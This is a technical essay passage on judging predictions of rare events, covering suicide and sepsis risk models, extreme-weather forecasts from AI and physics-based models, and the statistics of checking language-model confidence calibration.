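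The calls passed that test if at least 0.8% of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide, or if at least 0.07% would die by it. For the therapy, the thresholds were 1.7% for attempts and 0.2% for deaths. The models of Simon and colleagues are good enough for either response, since 5.4% of their flagged patients attempted suicide and 0.26% died by it within just 90 days. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (2024) cites a similar result from England, where doctors acting on a predicted risk of 1% saved money and slightly improved health in simulations of a tool for people with severe mental illness.

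Spittal and colleagues object that a high threshold for help leaves out most of the people who need it. In the cohort studies they pooled, the models missed more than half of the patients who later harmed themselves or died by suicide. They recommend assessing and helping everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm. Good evidence supports this when the help is cheap. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (2026) pooled 23 trials that measured repeat attempts and found that brief contacts reduced the odds of another attempt by 28%. The patients in these trials had already attempted suicide, so doctors can identify such patients without an algorithm.

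The objection is a good reason not to deny help to people a model has cleared, but it does not show that extra help for flagged patients is wasted. An evaluation of the VA's programme found 5% fewer recorded suicide attempts and no effect on deaths, but an effect on deaths would have been hard to detect. At 3.4 deaths a month, about 41 flagged patients die by suicide in a year. Cutting that by 17% would save seven lives, which is about as much as the number of deaths varies by chance from year to year.

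### What the AUC leaves out

Developers usually summarize a model's performance with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

The AUC compares one person who has the condition with one who doesn't, so it does not depend on how common the condition is. Simon and colleagues' models had an AUC of 0.85 for suicide attempts and 0.86 for suicide deaths, although their alarms about attempts were correct 20 times as often as their alarms about deaths. The AUC also gives equal weight to mistakes among low-scoring and high-scoring healthy people. For a condition that affects 1 person in 1,000, the high scorers matter most, because the top-scoring 1% of healthy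 people outnumber everyone with the condition by ten to one.

The AUC also doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a developer divided every forecast by ten, the AUC would stay the same. Few developers check calibration separately. In *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 167 models and found that developers had reported an AUC or its equivalent for 88% of them and assessed calibration for 9%.

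That review is more favourable to suicide prediction than the one by Spittal and colleagues. It found that five models, including those of Simon and colleagues, had good discrimination and adequate calibration in new patients. But among the 0.5% of patients with the highest scores, Simon and colleagues' models for suicide deaths overestimated the risk two- to fourfold.

### Moving a model to another hospital

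Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is more common among hospital patients than suicide, but models that predict it have similar trouble. Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a sepsis model in 2018 and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Outside studies found an average AUC of 0.65, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026).

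Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 visits to four American health systems. For each health system, they chose the alarm threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Patients with sepsis | False-positive rate | Correct alarms | Alarm threshold (score out of 100) |
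|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 17% | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 6.4% | 12% | 26% | 29 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 6% | 25% | 37 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 4% | 20% | 35 |

MetroHealth had the best AUC and a false-positive rate a third as high as Oregon's, but sepsis was less common at MetroHealth, so a smaller share of its alarms were correct. If sepsis had been as common there as in Oregon, about half of MetroHealth's alarms would have been correct.

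A change in the base rate also spoils calibration. Suppose a model is calibrated in one hospital and moves to another, where patients with and without sepsis look just as they did before but sepsis is more common. The correct forecast for each patient then follows from the old one:

correct odds = stated odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

The odds of sepsis are 3.7 times as high at a hospital with Oregon's sepsis rate as at one with MetroHealth's. If a model calibrated at the lower rate is used at the higher one, patients with a predicted 10% chance of sepsis really have a 29% chance, and those with a predicted 0.1% chance have a 0.37% chance. The AUC doesn't change, even though every forecast is too low and the near-certain all-clears are wrong almost four times as often as stated.

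Recalibration can fix this if the hospital knows its own base rate. One of Simon and colleagues' models understated the risk of suicide attempts at a new site, and researchers there improved its forecasts by recalibrating it. But patients also differ between hospitals. The sepsis model's AUC varied too, possibly because sepsis that begins in hospital is harder to predict than sepsis that patients already have when they arrive. The thresholds ranged from 14 to 37 even though each site had first tuned the model on its own past patients. A hospital that used another's threshold could therefore miss many more cases or raise many more false alarms.

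Researchers sometimes create the shift themselves. To give a model more examples of a rare outcome, they may train it on equal numbers of people with and without that outcome. If the real base rate is 1 in 1,000, this inflates the odds 999-fold, and the model gives a typical person a 50% risk. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that developers had used this kind of correction for rarity in 41 models and recalibrated only one of them afterwards.

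The same thing happens when researchers test a model on a sample with a larger share of cases than the population has. One study in the review by Spittal and colleagues compared people in Quebec who had died by suicide with a 1% random sample of the population. Among the people studied, 58% of the alarms were correct. But each person in the comparison group represents 100 people in Quebec. If the study included every suicide, counting each comparison person 100 times lowers the share of correct alarms to about 1.4%.

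### Outcomes that nobody sees

All these calculations require knowing what happened to the people the model cleared. Harris and colleagues could count the misses because death records cover every VA patient, flagged or not. Often, however, the prediction determines which outcomes anyone sees, a problem known as selective labels.

If doctors examine only the people a test flags, their records will show some correct alarms, some false alarms and no misses. The test will therefore appear to have a sensitivity of 100%, no matter how many cases it misses.

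Treatment also hides outcomes by preventing some of the illness a model predicts. If a model correctly gives 1,000 patients a 10% risk without treatment, and treatment halves it, 50 of them fall ill instead of 100, and the model appears to have overstated the risk. An engineer who recalibrated it on those records would lower the forecast to 5%. Doctors who treat only patients with a forecast risk above 8% would then stop treating the patients whom treatment had protected.

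The sepsis study had both problems. Its definition of sepsis required doctors to have ordered a culture and antibiotics, so it left out patients with untreated sepsis. An alert might lead doctors to order these, which would turn some false alarms into apparent successes. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because recorded sepsis rates did not change when the new model replaced the old one. They also repeated the analysis using only scores from before staff showed signs of suspecting sepsis, and the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The study also excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because they began in the first hour, before the blood test that the model needs.

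The cleanest solution is to run a model silently, so that nobody acts on its predictions. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions this way, but the hospitals relied on the alerts to care for patients. Another option is to withhold treatment from randomly chosen flagged patients, which is hard to justify if the treatment works. The VA's programme was running during the months that Harris and colleagues studied, so it may have prevented some of the outcomes the model predicted. They consider this effect minimal because the programme had changed the number of attempts and deaths very little.

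### Checking the cleared cases

Misses are easier to deal with than prevented outcomes, because auditors can check a random sample of the cleared cases. Suppose the test from the start of this section screens a million people. It clears about 990,000 of them, and if its sensitivity is 99%, ten of those have the condition. Auditors check a random 30,000 of the cleared cases and find no misses. By the rule of three, the miss rate among cleared cases could still be as high as 3 in 30,000, or 0.01%, which would mean about 99 missed cases.

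The test correctly flagged 990 people, so its sensitivity would be 99% if it missed ten people and 91% if it missed 99. The audit can't distinguish between these two cases. If there are only ten misses, it has a 74% chance of finding none. To rule out as few as ten, the auditors would need to check about 256,000 cases and find no misses. As with any clean result, this assumes that the check recognizes every miss.

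Auditors can do better if they have some idea where the misses are. In stratified sampling, they divide the cleared cases into groups, usually by score, and check a larger share of the groups where they expect more misses. They then weight each miss by the number of cases it represents:

estimated misses = Σ (N_h / n_h) × m_h

where N_h is the number of cases in group h, n_h is the number checked and m_h is the number of misses found. Without the weights, the estimate would be too high, because the auditors looked hardest where misses were most common. (Researchers who decide which of a language model's answers to check, based on its stated confidence, can use the same weights.)

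Suppose 40,000 of the cleared cases scored just below the alarm threshold and 950,000 scored far below it. The auditors check 20,000 of the borderline cases and 10,000 of the low-scoring ones, so each miss they find in the borderline group counts as 2 and each miss they find in the low-scoring group counts as 95. If nine of the ten real misses are borderline, the estimate has a standard error of about 10 misses, compared with 18 for a simple random sample of 30,000 cases.

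If all ten misses are low-scoring, the standard error rises to 31. Stratified sampling therefore makes the estimate more precise only if the scores are a good guide to where the errors are, and makes it less precise if the system is confidently wrong. It also weakens what we can conclude about the most confident predictions when an audit finds no misses. Finding none in 10,000 of the 950,000 low-scoring cases would still be consistent with up to 285 misses among them, nearly three times the limit from the simple random sample.

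## Forecasts of extreme weather

Weather services make forecasts for thousands of places every day and learn within days whether they were right. Researchers can therefore collect many examples even of events that any one place sees once in decades, such as record heat. But checking forecasts only against the extremes that happened favours forecasters who predict extremes too often.

### The forecaster's dilemma

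In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. In 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public, though Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, use the case to illustrate how people tend to judge forecasters only after disasters, which makes always predicting disaster a good strategy.

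Suppose a town floods on 10 days out of 1,000. A skilled forecaster gives a 40% chance of flooding on 20 of the days, and it floods on eight of those. On the other 980 days the forecaster gives a 0.2% chance, and it floods on two. These forecasts are calibrated and informative. An alarmist gives a 90% chance every day. On the ten flood days, the alarmist's average Brier score is 0.01 and the skilled forecaster's is 0.49, so the alarmist looks far better. But over all 1,000 days, the alarmist scores 0.80 and the skilled forecaster 0.007.

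Even a perfect forecaster looks too timid after an extreme event. Lerch and colleagues simulated outcomes by adding a part that a perfect forecaster knows in advance to a larger part that nobody can predict. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecaster's central prediction averages only 0.67, because much of an extreme outcome's size usually comes from the unpredictable part. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) makes the same point about calibrated forecasts in general. The problem is smaller when outcomes are highly predictable, because the unpredictable part is then small.

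Analysts can safely group cases by the forecast instead of by the outcome. An analyst who looks at every day with a 40% forecast of flooding will see the true proportion of floods to false alarms.

### Scores that concentrate on extremes

Modern forecasts of temperature or rainfall give a probability for every possible value. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and let y be the outcome. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the Brier score for the forecast at each threshold z, added up over all thresholds:

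CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome is at most z and 0 if not. A lower score is better. The threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies the integrand by a weight that depends on z. The simplest choice ignores everything below a high threshold t:

twCRPS = ∫ₜ^∞ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Suppose t is 35°C and a forecaster gives a 20% chance of 40°C and an 80% chance of 30°C. Between 35 and 40, F(z) is 0.8. If the temperature reaches 40°C, the score is 0.8² × 5, or 3.2. If it stays at 30°C, the score is 0.2² × 5, or 0.2. If 20% is the true chance, the forecaster averages 0.8. Someone who predicts 40°C every day scores 0 on hot days but 5 on all the others, for an average of 4. Someone who never predicts 40°C averages 1. The honest forecast gets the lowest, and therefore best, average because the average includes the days when nothing extreme happened.

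The table shows this effect in a simulation by Lerch and colleagues. The "uninformed" forecaster uses only the overall distribution of outcomes, and the "extremist" adds 2.5 to every perfect forecast.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Uninformed | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

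The weighted score again ranks the extremist last but barely separates the perfect forecaster from the uninformed one. In most of the other simulations, weighted scores were also no better than ordinary ones at detecting which of two forecasters was right.

A more basic limit of scores is that, under any proper scoring rule, a forecast can have the wrong tail (the part of the distribution that covers extreme values) and still have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several scores together does not solve this problem. They propose checking the tail's calibration directly.

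### Tail calibration

A forecaster is tail calibrated if two things hold above a high threshold t. The first is that outcomes pass the threshold as often as forecast, which analysts check with the occurrence ratio:

occurrence ratio = (number of outcomes above t) / (sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t)

If the forecasts imply 100 days above 35°C and there are 150, the ratio is 1.5 and the forecaster has understated the danger.

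The second is that outcomes above the threshold are as severe as forecast. For each one, analysts calculate

v = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

Suppose a forecast gave a 10% chance of more than 10 mm of rain and a 2% chance of more than 20 mm, and exactly 20 mm fell. Then v is (0.98 − 0.90)/0.10, or 0.8, which means the forecast implied an 80% chance that, if more than 10 mm fell, the total would be no more than 20 mm. If the severity forecasts are right, v is above 0.8 in a fifth of the cases that pass the threshold, above 0.9 in a tenth, and so on.

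Allen and colleagues combine the two checks in one curve. For each u between 0 and 1, they divide the number of cases above the threshold with v ≤ u by the sum of the forecast exceedance probabilities. A tail-calibrated forecaster's curve lies on the diagonal. The curve's height at u = 1 is the occurrence ratio. If the curve ends at the right height but dips below the diagonal before then, the extremes were worse than forecast. In the formal definition, the threshold rises towards the highest possible outcome, but real data contain too few cases at very high thresholds, so analysts try several high thresholds instead.

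A forecaster can pass the usual calibration check and still fail this one. For quantities, the usual check is where each outcome falls within its forecast distribution. A tenth of outcomes should land in the lowest tenth of the distribution, a tenth in the next, and so on. In a version of an example from the paper, the temperature is always between 20 and 30 degrees, with every value equally likely. The forecaster tosses a coin each day and spreads the probability evenly from 10 to 30 degrees after heads, or from 20 to 40 after tails. Outcomes always land in the upper half of the first forecast and the lower half of the second, so over many days they fill every tenth equally and the forecaster passes. Yet the forecasts give an average chance of 25% to temperatures above 30 degrees, which never happen.

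A stricter test would catch this forecaster. It requires outcomes to follow the stated distribution among the days that share a given forecast, and any forecaster who passes it is also calibrated in the tail. But real forecasts rarely repeat exactly, so analysts usually have to use the weaker check.

### A test on European rainfall

Allen and colleagues applied their method to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe. The forecasts came from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs its physics-based model 51 times, as an ensemble, to represent uncertainty. Taken literally, the ensemble gives zero probability to more rain than its wettest run produced, and it was badly calibrated for extreme rainfall.

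Forecasters usually correct an ensemble by fitting a smooth distribution to it. The paper compares a logistic distribution with a generalized extreme value distribution, which statisticians designed for extremes. Both made the forecasts much more reliable overall. The logistic version's CRPS was about 1% better, so anyone choosing by average score would have picked it. But above 10 mm and 15 mm, roughly the wettest 1% and 0.5% of cases, its tail was far too light, so it understated the chance of the heaviest rain. The extreme value version stayed close to calibrated at both thresholds.

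The extreme value version also failed some statistical tests, for its severity forecasts at 5 mm and 10 mm and, marginally, for its exceedance probabilities at 15 mm. These tests assume that all cases are independent, but one storm can soak many stations, so they probably overstate the evidence against the forecasts.

### Beyond the data

At 15 mm, this dataset contains about 400 outcomes above the threshold. For an event with a 1 in 100,000 chance, it would be expected to contain fewer than one. To put a probability on such events, statisticians turn to extreme value theory. In its peaks-over-threshold method, they count how often outcomes pass a high threshold t and then fit a curve to the amounts by which they pass it:

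P(Y > t + x) = P(Y > t) × (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The last factor comes from the generalized Pareto distribution. The scale σ describes the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ describes how quickly larger excesses become rarer. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and very large values remain possible. If ξ is zero, the factor becomes e^(−x/σ). If ξ is negative, outcomes have a maximum. For a broad class of distributions, the excesses approach this distribution as the threshold rises. Allen and colleagues show that when this holds for both the outcomes and the forecasts, tail calibration amounts to getting the exceedance frequency, the scale and the shape right.

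The shape matters enormously far from the data and very little close to it. Suppose 1% of days have more than 10 mm of rain and σ is 5 mm. The chance of more than 15 mm is 0.37% if ξ is 0 and 0.40% if ξ is 0.2. The chance of more than 50 mm is 1 in 300,000 in the first case and 1 in 12,000 in the second. With 100 independent excesses, the margin of error on ξ is about 0.2 either way, so the data could easily fail to show which of these answers is right. (Researchers have used the same kind of extrapolation to estimate how often language models will misbehave.)

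### Training forecasters for the tail

Developers normally train a forecasting model to get the best average score. Extremes are too rare to affect that average much, so how well the model forecasts them can depend on chance. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) trained the same neural network 100 times to forecast wind speeds at 124 British weather stations three days ahead, changing only the random elements of the training. The 100 networks had almost the same continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and the same overall calibration. But for winds above 12.5 metres per second, about the top 2.5%, some were reasonably calibrated and others were badly miscalibrated. A developer who trained one network and checked only its overall performance would not know whether its forecasts of strong winds were calibrated.

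The researchers then added a penalty to the training objective. One version used the average distance between the tail calibration curve and the diagonal, and the other used the threshold-weighted CRPS. They tried both on the neural network, a simpler linear model, and a generative network that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The table shows the changes on later data that the models had not seen.

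| Model | Penalty | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tail miscalibration | 65% lower | 187% higher | 4.77% worse |
| Linear | Weighted score | 45% lower | 14% higher | 0.09% worse |
| Neural network | Tail miscalibration | 2% lower | 16% higher | 0.12% worse |
| Neural network | Weighted score | 49% lower | 10% lower | 0.11% worse |
| Generative network | Tail miscalibration | 57% lower | 42% higher | 0.98% worse |
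| Generative network | Weighted score | 49% lower | 1% lower | 0.15% worse |

The 187% looks worse than it is, because the linear model started out well calibrated overall and poorly calibrated in the tail. In absolute terms, its calibration improved more in the tail than it worsened elsewhere. The weighted score seems like the better option, since it removed nearly half of the tail miscalibration in all three models with almost no loss of accuracy. But the top 2.5% of winds are not very extreme, and Wessel and colleagues had too little data to test higher thresholds.

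### AI weather models and broken records

Physics-based models forecast the weather by solving equations for how the atmosphere moves. AI models learn from decades of past weather, and many are now more accurate on average. Record-breaking weather is a harder test for AI models because their training data contains no values that extreme for that place and time of year.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares HRES, ECMWF's best single physics-based run, with the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. It tests them on weather in 2020 that broke the monthly record for 1979 to 2017. Counting each grid cell and time separately, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. HRES had smaller errors than all three AI models on every type of record and at almost every lead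 time. The AI forecasts also fell further short when a record was broken by a wider margin, as if they had a soft cap near the old record.

But this comparison selects cases by outcome, which is the forecaster's dilemma again. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, including the lead author of the first study, repeated it for 2022 and counted false alarms as well. These are their results for heat records:

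| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were wrong | Records forecast for each one that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES correctly forecast more heat records partly because it forecast far too many. The AI models forecast too few, which their training helps to explain. Each gives a single number, and developers typically train such models to minimize the squared error or something similar. If there is a 30% chance of 42°C and a 70% chance of 36°C, the average, 37.8°C, has the smallest expected squared error. A model that gives this answer will not forecast that a 40°C record will be broken, even if it has estimated the probabilities perfectly. HRES simulates one possible future, so it will sometimes show 42°C.

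Which model does best therefore depends on the score. HRES did best when Biegert and colleagues scored only the records that occurred. It did worse than every AI model at longer ranges under a squared error that concentrates on values beyond the record but includes false alarms. That score can penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, while someone responsible for evacuations might well want misses to be penalized more heavily.

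Another approach measures how much information each forecast contains. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, turned each model's single-number forecasts into calibrated probabilities, using the outcomes that followed similar forecasts, and then applied the threshold-weighted CRPS. The resulting scores measure what a forecaster could get out of the model after correction, not how reliable its raw output is. GraphCast beat HRES on every kind of monthly record they tested. When the same method was applied to the 2022 forecasts, HRES did best at short range and had no consistent advantage at longer ranges.

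Zhang and colleagues anticipated this objection and varied the threshold at which each model's forecast counted as a record. HRES still had the better trade-off between misses and false alarms. HRES was also more accurate than GraphCast among cases where both had forecast a record. The forecaster's dilemma therefore probably does not explain their whole result. However, they tested only models that forecast a single value rather than probabilities.

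### Comparing whole ensembles

The newest AI models produce ensembles, so researchers can compare their probabilities directly with those of a physics-based ensemble. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two Google models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, the Brier scores for record heat were 24% better for WeatherNext 2 than for ECMWF's ensemble, and 21% better for WeatherGen.

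The AI models were also better calibrated in the tail. Records happened 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2 forecast and about 0.95 times as often as WeatherGen forecast, but 1.48 times as often as the raw ECMWF ensemble forecast. After a standard statistical correction, that ensemble forecast too many records, which happened 0.72 times as often as predicted.

Depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every run in the ECMWF ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. For example, twelve hours before London's record on 19 July 2022, all 50 ECMWF runs forecast a lower temperature than the city reached, while the AI models still gave that temperature a substantial probability. The corrected ECMWF ensemble missed as few records as WeatherNext 2, but it did so by forecasting too many, so counting misses is not enough to judge a forecast.

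For weather this extreme, even the outcomes are uncertain. Researchers usually check forecasts against a reconstruction of the weather on a global grid, but reconstructions differ. One that Wessel and colleagues used contained 795,818 heat records for 2022 and another contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. When scored against the second, the AI models lost much of their advantage, and at midnight Greenwich time the ECMWF ensemble had the better Brier score for records. Because the reconstructions disagreed, the researchers also checked the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. On those readings, WeatherNext 2 beat the ECMWF ensemble by 10% to 19%, depending on the time of day. But about half of the station records were hotter than every run of either AI model, compared with 62% to 63% for ECMWF.

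This is good evidence that AI ensembles now forecast record heat better than the physics-based ensemble of 2022 did. The evidence covers only one year and one variable, and the hundreds of thousands of records come from far fewer heatwaves. ECMWF has since increased its ensemble's resolution. Forecasts of cold, wind and heavy rain still need the same test. Physics World reports that the researchers who found HRES better at forecasting records are now testing probabilistic AI models too.

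Hurricanes are rarer still. Earlier AI models predicted their paths well but tended to underestimate their strength, according to the studies that Biegert and colleagues cite. Google DeepMind's newer hurricane model has compared well with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center, which are hard to match because the forecasters can consult many models. But this comparison is of average accuracy, and a single season has too few extreme storms to show whether the model's probabilities for them are right.

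### What extrapolation rests on

Any forecast of something unprecedented depends on an assumption that cannot be fully checked against past outcomes. Extreme value theory assumes that the tail of the distribution keeps the same shape beyond the largest observation. Its simplest form also assumes that the climate is not changing. Physics-based models assume that their equations, and the approximations needed to solve them, still work in conditions nobody has observed. AI models depend on new extremes resembling something in their training data.

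That resemblance can be to weather in another part of the world. A temperature that is unprecedented in London can be ordinary in Madrid, and global training data include many hot days. GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, and Zhang and colleagues say it may have learned from similar storms elsewhere. They also cite a study in which another AI model, FourCastNet, forecast tropical cyclones substantially better when its training data included strong ones.

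The soft cap they found is weaker evidence of a failure to extrapolate than it seems. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, even the perfect forecaster's central prediction falls further short as outcomes become more extreme, by an average of 1.3 when the outcome is 2 and by 2 when it is 3. This does not explain why HRES fell short by less than the AI models did, although that may be partly because HRES forecasts too many heat records.

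A more direct test is to remove the most extreme events from the training data, retrain the model, and see whether it can still forecast them. Wessel and colleagues recommend such experiments because their results do not rule out that AI models forecast poorly beyond the range of their training data. KIT (2026), from the Karlsruhe university where some of the researchers work, lists possible remedies if they do: adding simulated extremes to the training data, borrowing training methods from extreme value statistics, and combining AI with physics-based models. Simulated extremes would give a model more examples to learn from, but the simulator would determine how frequent and severe they were, so its assumptions about extremes would need checking too.

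## Measuring the stated confidence of language models that are rarely wrong

Evaluators of language models don't have to wait for outcomes, because benchmark questions come with an answer key. They record the model's confidence in each answer, either by asking the model for a number or by reading the probability it gave to that answer, and then compare confidence with accuracy.

Some gaps between stated confidence and accuracy are large enough for any method to detect. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100 on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often and was right on 85% of those questions. It is harder to tell whether a model's answers at 99% confidence are right 99% or 98% of the time. The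 usual measure is binned expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

### Two biases in binned ECE

Chance makes ECE too high. Suppose a model is always about 90% confident and is right 90% of the time, and an evaluator sorts 200 of its answers into ten bins of 20. A bin should contain 18 right answers, but many will contain 16, 17, 19 or 20. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so these accidents add up instead of cancelling. For a calibrated model with accuracy p, B equally full bins and n answers, the result is on average about

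0.8 × √(p(1 − p)B/n)

which is about 5 percentage points here, although the true error is zero. With 20,000 answers it would be about 0.5 points.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated models with known calibration errors and found that estimates of the error are most biased for perfectly calibrated models. They needed over 10,000 answers to detect an error of 2 percentage points, and with fewer than 500 they could reliably detect only errors above 10 points. Bins with equal numbers of answers gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width, which put most of a confident model's answers in the top bin.

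Wide bins can also make ECE too low. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time when it states 91%, and 93% of the time when it states 99%. A bin that mixes the two equally has an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 95%, so it adds nothing to ECE, though every forecast in it is off by 6 points. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it. For one image classifier, the measured error was about 2 points with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins.

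The number of bins changes the measured expected calibration error (ECE) because it determines which bias is larger. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), going from five bins to twenty raised the ECE of the same data from 13.3 points to 15.6. The ranking of the three sets of confidences being compared stayed the same, so the choice of bins matters less when the differences between sets are large.

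### Testing for miscalibration

Evaluators can remove much of the upward bias by working with squared gaps. Luck inflates the square of a bin's gap by an amount that they can estimate from the same answers and subtract:

corrected squared gap = (average of y − x)² − (sum of (y − x)²) / n_b²

Here x is the stated probability, y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and n_b is the number of answers in the bin. Meteorologists introduced this kind of correction. Kumar and colleagues show that it makes the number of labels needed proportional to √B instead of B.

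In *T-Cal*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022) turn the corrected gap into a statistical test. They calculate it with 2, 4, 8 and more bins, because errors that vary over small ranges of confidence show up only in narrow bins. They then simulate outcomes for a calibrated model with the same confidences, and report miscalibration only if the real gap is larger than chance would plausibly produce. On one image benchmark, a classifier with an ECE of 0.62 points failed their tests and another with 1.13 points passed, so a lower ECE is not always better evidence of calibration. Passing doesn't prove calibration, since the sample may be too small to reveal miscalibration.

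Lee and colleagues also prove that no test can work unless accuracy changes gradually with confidence. Otherwise a model could be overconfident at 99.01%, underconfident at 99.02% and so on, and no finite sample would contain enough answers at each level. If accuracy does change gradually, detecting a gap between confidence and accuracy that is a tenth as large takes about 300 times as many labels.

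*Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2024) avoids this assumption by measuring how far the forecasts would have to move, on average, to become calibrated. The model that alternates between 99.01% and 99.02% is nearly calibrated on this measure, because tiny changes to its forecasts would make it calibrated. With this measure, finding a miscalibration a tenth as large takes 100 times as many labels.

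### The verification tax

None of these results depends on how often the model is wrong. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, adds the error rate, ε, and asks how accurately anyone could estimate ECE from m labelled answers. Let Δ(p) be the accuracy of answers with confidence p, minus p. Wang assumes that

|Δ(p₁) − Δ(p₂)| ≤ L × |p₁ − p₂|

The constant L limits how fast the gap can change. If L is 1, the gap at 91% confidence is within one point of the gap at 90%. If L is large, answers at one confidence level are little help in estimating the gap at the next.

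With B bins of equal width, the gap varies by at most L/B within a bin, so binning hides at most about that much error. A model that is rarely wrong has outcomes with a variance of about ε, so luck adds about √(εB/m). More bins reduce the hidden error but increase the noise. The two are equal when B is (L²m/ε)^(1/3), and the error is then about

(Lε/m)^(1/3)

Wang's main theorem is that no method can do better, apart from a logarithmic factor. The MMLU benchmark has 14,042 multiple-choice questions. For a model that gets 15% of them wrong, with L at 1, the best number of bins is about 45 and the error is 0.022. Wang calls this error the verification floor and recommends treating smaller differences as ties.

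*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) had already derived the dependence on sample size, with an error that shrinks with the cube root of the sample, and it cited a matching limit from regression theory. The floor is only an order-of-magnitude figure, because it sets an unknown constant to 1 and L is hard to estimate. For one model on MMLU, Wang gives L as 2.45 in one table and 5 in another, which raises the floor from 3.1 points to 3.9.

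Wang also argues that if a system chains K steps, the effort of checking it grows as L^K, so ten steps with L at 2 would take 1,024 times as much effort as one. But L^K is roughly an upper bound on the whole chain's constant, so it doesn't show that any real chain takes that much effort to check. For a real chain of two models, Wang estimated a constant of 3.05, compared with 1.41 for a single model.

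### Detecting a gap and estimating the average

Wang sums up the result as "better models are harder to audit". As models improve, the floor falls in absolute terms but rises relative to the error rate. How much harder auditing becomes depends on the question, and the paper conflates two. Its introduction gives 1/ε² as the number of labels needed for meaningful verification, while its theorem on when miscalibration becomes detectable gives 1/ε.

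The 1/ε figure applies to detecting a gap as large as the error rate at one confidence level. The 1/ε² figure applies to estimating the average gap across all levels to within the error rate, and is more exactly L/ε². The table shows both with L = 1 and constants omitted.

| Error rate | Floor with 14,042 labels | Labels to detect a gap as large as the error rate | Labels to estimate the average gap that precisely |
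|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.2 points | 7 | 44 |
| 5% | 1.5 points | 20 | 400 |
| 1% | 0.9 points | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.4 points | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Suppose a model always states 99% confidence, and an evaluator wants to know whether it is right only 98% of the time. The evaluator needs about 900 answers to detect this 80% of the time while wrongly flagging a calibrated model at most 5% of the time. Wang's figure of 15 labels for this case is only a minimum, below which the theorem rules out detection. A model with 98% accuracy would get all 15 answers right 74% of the time.

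The figure of 10,000 labels, however, is probably too high. Wang's formula keeps the range of confidences the same width as errors become rarer. But a roughly calibrated model with 1% errors has an average confidence of about 99%, so most of its confidences must be close to 100%. If they all lie between 98% and 100%, the gap can vary by only 2L points, and repeating the calculation for that range gives about 200 labels when L is 1. Wang's proof of the lower limit doesn't establish the larger figure, because it uses a range centred on 1 − ε. That range can't be wider than 2ε, since confidence can't exceed 100%.

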